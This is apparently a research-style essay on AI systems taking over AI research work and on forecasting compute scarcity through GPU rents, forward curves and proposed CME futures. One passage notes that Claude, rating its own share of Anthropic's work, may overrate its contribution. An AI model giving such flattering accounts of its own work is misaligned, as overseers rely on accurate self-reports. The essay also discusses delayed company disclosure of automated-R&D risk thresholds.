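For the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated each category on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

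The 26% doesn't measure how much faster people work. If Claude saved all the human time on the tasks it led and none on the others, Anthropic's staff could do about 1.35 times as much as before. For Cotra's tenfold boost, they would also have to do the remaining 74% about seven times as fast. That is possible because Claude also helps with most of the other work, but the published figures don't establish it.

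Tadepalli notes that Anthropic weighted each category by the staff time spent on it and published only the totals. If the weights reflect the time people spend now, a task that Claude has made very quick counts for less than it did a year ago, and the 26% understates how much work has shifted to Claude. But Claude may overrate its own contribution. A regular series produced the same way would still be useful, because a constant bias would affect the trend less than the level.

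### More capable or cheaper to run?

AI can take over research either by learning to do more kinds of tasks or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) models both, calling the first capability and the second efficiency. Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency.

The two can limit progress in turn. The table applies the model to a lab with 100 human researchers. It uses an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, instead of Tadepalli's 0.61, to keep the arithmetic simple. It measures AI labour by the number of researchers AI could replace on the tasks it can do.

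| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 300 | 300 |
| 50% | 900 | 360 |
| 75% | 300 | 400 |
| 90% | 300 | 400 |
| 75% | 900 | 800 |

When AI can do half the tasks, tripling AI labour raises research effort by only 20%, because people must do the other half. Raising the share of tasks AI can do to 75% helps more than that. The lab is then using all its human and AI labour fully. Teaching the AI more tasks would add nothing, because the same amount of AI labour would have to cover more work, but tripling AI labour would now double research effort.

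Tadepalli used this model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. That would require both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Capability probably improves fast enough. Efficiency must at least double with each doubling of cumulative research, and his central estimate is that it increases by a factor of about 2.1. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against treating that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

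If he is right, GPU rents may rise as AI takes over research. In the model, doubling inference chips adds as much AI labour as doubling efficiency, so a lab held back by efficiency has a strong reason to get more chips. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and these would probably add to demand.

The public price of open-weight models that reach a fixed score on a science benchmark may be a clue to hidden AI labour. The fall in this price is Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improved about 3.2-fold a year, though the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8. If this improvement sped up, agents inside the labs would probably be getting cheaper too. But a price war can also push prices down, and open models are some way behind those the labs use themselves.

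### If labs see the change coming

Labs know their own plans, so they may act long before a shortage arrives. Suppose the example lab expects to have 100 blocks in month 8 and needs six months to recruit a researcher. It should start looking in month 2, when it has only 70 blocks and 30 of its researchers have no chips. This would look wasteful to an outsider. If the new researchers arrive at the same rate as the new chips, neither input is ever idle and the value of compute never collapses, so the job adverts would be the only warning of the change.

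Orders and contracts should move before prices in markets where buyers plan ahead. For example, cloud companies told TSMC they had planned their power supply five or six years in advance. Contracts signed today for later use of an input may also show what buyers expect, if outsiders can see the terms.

Orders show what labs expect, and labs can be wrong. Several had ordered too little compute before the spring of 2026. A lab may also place a large order because credit is cheap or because it wants to keep chips from competitors. Researchers are harder to reserve than chips because they can leave, though OpenAI's special awards, paid over two years, come close to buying their labour in advance.

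Advance purchases reveal least about the change from human to AI researchers. A lab that expects to need more AI labour will order more chips, but the order looks the same as one for chips to serve customers. Hiring might slow, but the lab could also keep hiring people to supervise its agents.

A company's disclosures may be more informative here. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting such progress. Cotra quotes Anthropic's early November filing as saying that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

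Disclosures can be late or vague too. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, almost four months before Anthropic said so.

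## Have markets foreseen such changes, and could compute futures help?

Markets have often misjudged how scarce compute would be. In late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling, just before they rose by nearly 40%. Several exchanges now want to offer futures on GPU rents, which would at least attach specific prices and dates to such expectations.

### Forecasts from 2023 to early 2026

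GPUs had no public forward price during the 2023 shortage. SiliconANGLE describes long-term price discovery as alien to the industry, so expectations have to be inferred from the contracts people signed and how long they thought a chip would last.

Customers who signed long contracts in 2023 were guarding against a lasting shortage. A customer who agreed in mid-2023 to pay $3.05 an hour for two years would have been paying about 50% more by the end of 2024 than a new customer, who could sign a one-year contract for about $2.00 an hour.

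Sceptics erred in the other direction, underestimating how long GPUs would stay in demand. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026) quotes Stephen Balaban, a senior executive at the neocloud Lambda, who recalls people saying that GPUs would last only three or five years. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers renewing some H100 contracts until 2028. Balaban rents out GPUs, so he has a financial interest in the sceptics being wrong. But MBI Deep Dives argues that rents for old chips would be much lower if coding agents such as Claude Code had not taken off, and doubts that sellers can foresee such demand either.

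By late 2025, the one-year H100 price had fallen from $2.00 to $1.70 in about 11 months. At that pace, it would have reached $1.58 in March 2026, but the actual price was $2.35. A forecaster who extended the trend would have been 77 cents too low, and one who assumed no change would have been 65 cents too low.

In April 2026, SemiAnalysis predicted that rents were more likely to rise than fall. B200 rents then rose steeply, as predicted, but the shortage was already obvious to anyone trying to rent a GPU when SemiAnalysis made the forecast.

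### What share prices missed

Investors in companies that rent out GPUs were slower to change their minds. SemiAnalysis noted in April that shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN were near the bottom of their 6-to-12-month range. It blamed a lingering belief in an eventual glut.

Weak shares don't prove that investors expected lower rents in 2026. A neocloud that has rented out 90% of its chips on five-year contracts gains only 10% in revenue if market rents double. Share prices also depend on profits years ahead. Suppose investors expected a neocloud to earn $100 million a year for five years, or $500 million in total. After a jump in rents, they might expect $150 million in the first year but only $80 million in each of the next four, because high rents encourage competitors to build. The total falls to $470 million, so the shares could drop while rents rise.

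AI shares fell much more widely in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% on 5 November, which took it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The index was slightly lower on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

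GPU rents didn't fall with share prices. Despite the reports of unsold servers, B200 rents were 20–40% higher in early December than three months earlier. Rents may yet fall in 2027, in which case the drop in share prices will look like an early warning.

Even then, whether GPU rents rose or fell would depend on the reason for the warning. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Poor returns would reduce demand for GPUs and push rents down. Tighter financing and slower construction would hurt chipmakers too, but they would also limit the supply of compute, which could push rents up.

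### How GPU futures would work

A forward contract fixes a price today for something delivered later. Futures are standardised forward contracts that trade on an exchange, which collects deposits from both sides and demands more from whoever is losing.

CME Group, a large US futures exchange, plans one futures contract for the H100 and another for the B200. According to CME Group's *Compute Futures*, each covers 730 GPU-hours, about what one GPU provides in a month. Buyers could choose any month up to 36 months ahead. The contracts settle in cash against Silicon Data's indexes of the hourly on-demand rents that neoclouds charge. The smallest price movement is one cent per GPU-hour, or $7.30 per contract.

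Suppose a lab will need 1,000 B200s next June and buys 1,000 June contracts at $6 per GPU-hour. If the index settles at $8, the contracts pay the lab $1.46 million, which covers the increase in its rent. If the index settles at $5, the lab loses $730,000 on the contracts but saves about as much on rent. A neocloud could sell the same contracts to protect itself against a fall in rental prices.

The lab would still have to find 1,000 B200s. A cash payment would not have supplied them in the spring of 2026, when many providers were sold out. A cash-settled futures price can therefore show what traders expect GPUs to cost, but not how many buyers will be unable to get them.

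Better forward prices would help with decisions such as how much to pay to get electricity sooner. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values each GPU-hour lost while a data centre waits for power at $2.40, a spot price for the H100. At that rate, a one-year delay to 100,000 GPUs costs $2.1 billion. If the forward price for that year were $4, the loss would be $3.5 billion, and the owner could justify paying much more for power to avoid the delay.

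### The regulator's review

In August, CME Group (2026) announced that it would launch the contracts on 5 October, pending review by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). On 19 August, the CFTC asked the public for advice in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The request proposes no new rules, as Willkie's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) explains.

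CME missed its planned date. The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval by early October. The comment period ran until 20 October (Baker Botts, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*, 2026), and the CFTC received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). In October, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, said he hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026). CME still listed the contracts as pending review in early December.

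US exchanges may list only contracts that are hard to manipulate, and the CFTC has doubts about the prices behind compute futures. Most compute is sold in private deals, and a few large companies may have a lot of influence over prices. The CFTC asks how an exchange could stop a cloud company from moving an index by changing its posted rate or by steering chips towards or away from a marketplace covered by the index. A company holding futures on a million GPU-hours would gain $100,000 from each 10-cent rise in the index, and raising the posted rate on a few idle chips might cost it almost nothing.

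CME has competitors. According to Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*, Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans to use Ornn's prices, and Architect Financial Technologies plans to use an index from Compute Desk. On 3 September, Nodal Exchange announced cash-settled contracts based on Compute Desk's index, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

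### Forward prices that already exist

Silicon Data has published a forward curve, a series of prices for different future dates, since spring 2026. CFA UK explains that the curve comes from rental contracts of different lengths, not from futures trades. For example, if a six-month contract costs $5.00 per GPU-hour and a twelve-month contract costs $4.50, the second six months implicitly cost $4.00, ignoring interest.

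SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve* reports that, in the first results, long contracts cost about as much as on-demand rental, and sometimes more. This gave little sign that the market expected rents to fall. These prices were a better guide to the rest of 2026 than the industry's view a few months earlier. But some buyers were paying for certainty of supply, so the high prices for long contracts may not have reflected a forecast of rents.

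A discount on long contracts can also be a misleading guide to expected prices. In November, the B300's median advertised price was $9.32 on demand and $5.02 with a commitment. If the commitment lasted a year and the discount reflected only an expected steady fall in on-demand prices, those prices would have to drop to $0.72 by the end of the commitment. Hardly anyone can have expected that, so part of the discount must have another cause, such as providers' willingness to accept less from customers who commit to stay.

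The prediction market Kalshi takes bets on weekly and monthly GPU prices. In July it began publishing forward curves based on this trading for the B200, H200 and A100, according to Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026). No one can trade the curves, but traders can use the underlying markets to lock in a price. Duffy has asked why CME's contract needs such a long review when Kalshi already offers something similar (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026).

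These bets can show how uncertain traders are as well as what they expect. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the B200 rents for at least $6 next month trades at 50 cents, while similar contracts for $5 and $7 trade at 80 and 20 cents. Traders then think there is about an even chance that the rent will be at least $6, and roughly a one-in-five chance that it will be $7 or more.

### Why compute is not like oil

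Storage ties the forward price of oil to today's price. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel, and storing it for six months costs $5, including interest. If the six-month forward price were $80, traders could buy oil now, store it, sell it forward and lock in a $5 profit. Their trades would push the two prices together until the gap was no more than about $5.

Nobody can do this with GPU-hours. A GPU that sits idle this afternoon can't provide two hours of work in an hour next June. The forward price therefore depends on what people think will happen and on how much they will pay to avoid risk:

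forward price = expected future price + risk premium

The premium can be negative. Keynes argued in 1930 that if more people want to sell forward than to buy, speculators will take on the sellers' risk only at a discount. *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* (2026) describes the same forces in electricity, another product that is hard to store. The forward price rises above the expected price when retailers who fear price spikes pay extra to fix their costs, and falls below it when generators are more worried about their income.

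In compute, the anxious sellers would be neoclouds that have borrowed to buy chips, and the anxious buyers would be labs that fear another shortage. Suppose B200s rent for $5.80 today and everyone expects $6.00 in six months. If neoclouds accept a forward price of $5.50 to be sure of repaying their loans, that price is below today's even though everyone expects rents to rise.

Today's rents are still linked to expected future rents in two ways. A lab can postpone an experiment if it expects compute to be much cheaper soon. A company that expects high rents for years can buy a chip, which is a bundle of future GPU-hours, if it can find one and has a site with power to run it. Both links are weaker than the one storage creates for oil, so forward prices for compute could move a long way without any change in today's rents.

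Because compute can't be stored, its forward price can reflect news about next year that has no effect on today's supply, which makes it useful for forecasting. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, cites electricity as proof that futures can work without storage. Xing proposes futures on AI tokens instead of GPUs, and estimates from a simulation that they could reduce the volatility of companies' compute costs by 62–78%. The simulation assumes an explosion in demand, so the estimate applies to a turbulent market that does not yet exist.

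### Three reasons for a falling curve

In the summer of 2026, John Arnold, a former energy trader on Meta's board, said that compute was "backwardated", meaning that forward prices were below today's. MBI Deep Dives saw less conflict than there might seem between this remark and Meta's buying compute as fast as it could. Forward prices indicate what someone who rents out GPUs can expect to earn, but Meta uses its GPUs to improve its models and sell advertising. It may lose more by waiting two years than it would save on chips.

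A falling curve could mean that traders expect more GPUs, a better chip or weaker demand, each of which has different implications for a lab. Suppose a B200 rents for $6 an hour today, but the forward price for use in a year is $3. Traders might expect new data centres to open. They might expect a new chip that does three times as much work for $9 an hour, in which case few customers would pay more than $3 for a B200. Or they might expect AI companies to have fewer customers than the companies had hoped.

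Other forward prices, along with the amount of compute that customers have booked, would help to tell these apart.

| What traders expect | Forward rents for other chips | Forward prices of memory and data centre space | GPU-hours booked for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More GPUs | Fall about as much as the B200's | High for whatever builders still lack | Rise |
| A better chip | High for the new chip, low for older ones | Little change | Move to the new chip |
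| Weaker demand | Fall about as much as the B200's | Fall | Fall |

The first and third cases are the hardest to tell apart, because the price of memory will fall in both. If memory has been holding up construction and becomes plentiful, data centre space should become more expensive, since more servers will need it. Weaker demand would make both memory and space cheaper.

Even if a compute futures curve falls because demand is weaker, labs haven't necessarily run short of ideas or researchers. If customers use less AI, a lab can give the spare chips to its researchers, who may still have a long queue of experiments. The curve would look much the same if it fell because researchers couldn't use any more compute.

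### What futures would not show

A thinly traded contract can give a precise price that reflects the opinions of very few people. Hedgers need someone to take the other side of their trades, and speculators may avoid a market they can't leave quickly. Enron tried and failed to create a market in internet bandwidth, which is as perishable as compute. The market for compute is large enough. The CFTC cites an estimate that the world's installed AI compute provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. But most of this compute never trades at a public price, and large sellers may prefer to keep it that way. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* quotes Don Wilson, whose trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, saying that hyperscalers "benefit from opaque pricing".

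The indexes also differ. In early December, the B200 was priced at $6.62 on one index and $8.92 on another. On 1,000 monthly contracts, that difference is worth $1.7 million, so two exchanges could offer very different forward prices even if their traders agree about the future. According to Transformer, identical Nvidia GPUs can differ in performance by as much as 38% in practice. A cloud company could also report a high GPU price while giving the customer a hidden discount on storage. An index of neocloud rents may move differently from the prices in the biggest labs' private deals.

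A three-year forward curve for one chip reflects both the scarcity of compute and the ageing of the chip. Xing puts Nvidia's product cycle at 18–24 months, so today's latest chip will be at least one generation behind by the end of CME's curve. A 60% drop in the B200's forward price over three years might therefore be no evidence of whether compute will be scarce in 2029. A contract for a fixed unit of calculation would avoid this problem, but its designers would have to decide how many H100-hours an hour on a new chip is worth. Li and colleagues report that CME and Silicon Data announced such a unit in May 2026, but the final contracts cover hours of a named chip.

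Researchers and data have no comparable futures market. A lab can't fix a price today for an unspecified researcher's work in June 2028. Retention awards and multi-year data licences fix some future payments, but only for particular people or archives. If GPU futures fell by 30%, outsiders would know that traders expected cheaper compute, but not whether they also expected researchers to become more expensive. Outsiders would need to know both to judge whether traders expected the scarce input to change.

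### A fair test

The simplest forecast to compare with a forward price is that rents won't change. To compare the two, an analyst would record the forward prices for delivery in three, six and twelve months on a fixed day each month, along with that day's index value. The analyst would have to check both forecasts against the same index. In this invented example, each forecast is for six months ahead.

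| Rent today | Forward price | Rent six months later | Error of forward price | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $5.00 | $4.80 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| $4.80 | $4.20 | $5.60 | $1.40 | $0.80 |
| $5.60 | $5.10 | $5.20 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Average error | | | $0.57 | $0.80 |

The forward price does 29% better here, even though it got the direction wrong once. Three forecasts are far too few to settle the question. Five years of monthly forecasts would be more convincing, but the twelve-month forecasts overlap so much that 60 of them contain only about five separate years of evidence. The test would also need to include both a shortage and a glut, because any method can look good while prices drift slowly in one direction.

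Old chips normally lose value, so a forecast of "no change" may be too easy to beat. The analyst should also compare forward prices with a forecast of steady decline, based only on prices known when the forecast was made. The analyst could also correct forward prices for the risk premium, again using only data available at the time. If past forward prices had been 5% too low on average, the analyst could raise the next one by 5%.

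The choice of index could also determine which forecast looks most accurate. SemiAnalysis rejects implausible jumps in its composite index and carries the last price forward for a while when a source is missing. Over a few hours, both practices make a forecast of no change look more accurate than it is. Posted on-demand rates, which seldom change, cause the same problem over several months. Monthly average prices from completed rentals would reduce the problem.

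For detecting a change in the scarce input, a forward curve's average error matters less than whether it predicts large price moves. An analyst could define a warning in advance as a forward price for delivery in six months that is at least 20% below the current price, then count the warnings followed by a fall of that size, the false alarms, and the falls that came without a warning. Determining whether the warnings were related to research would also require the labs' own records of what was delaying their experiments.
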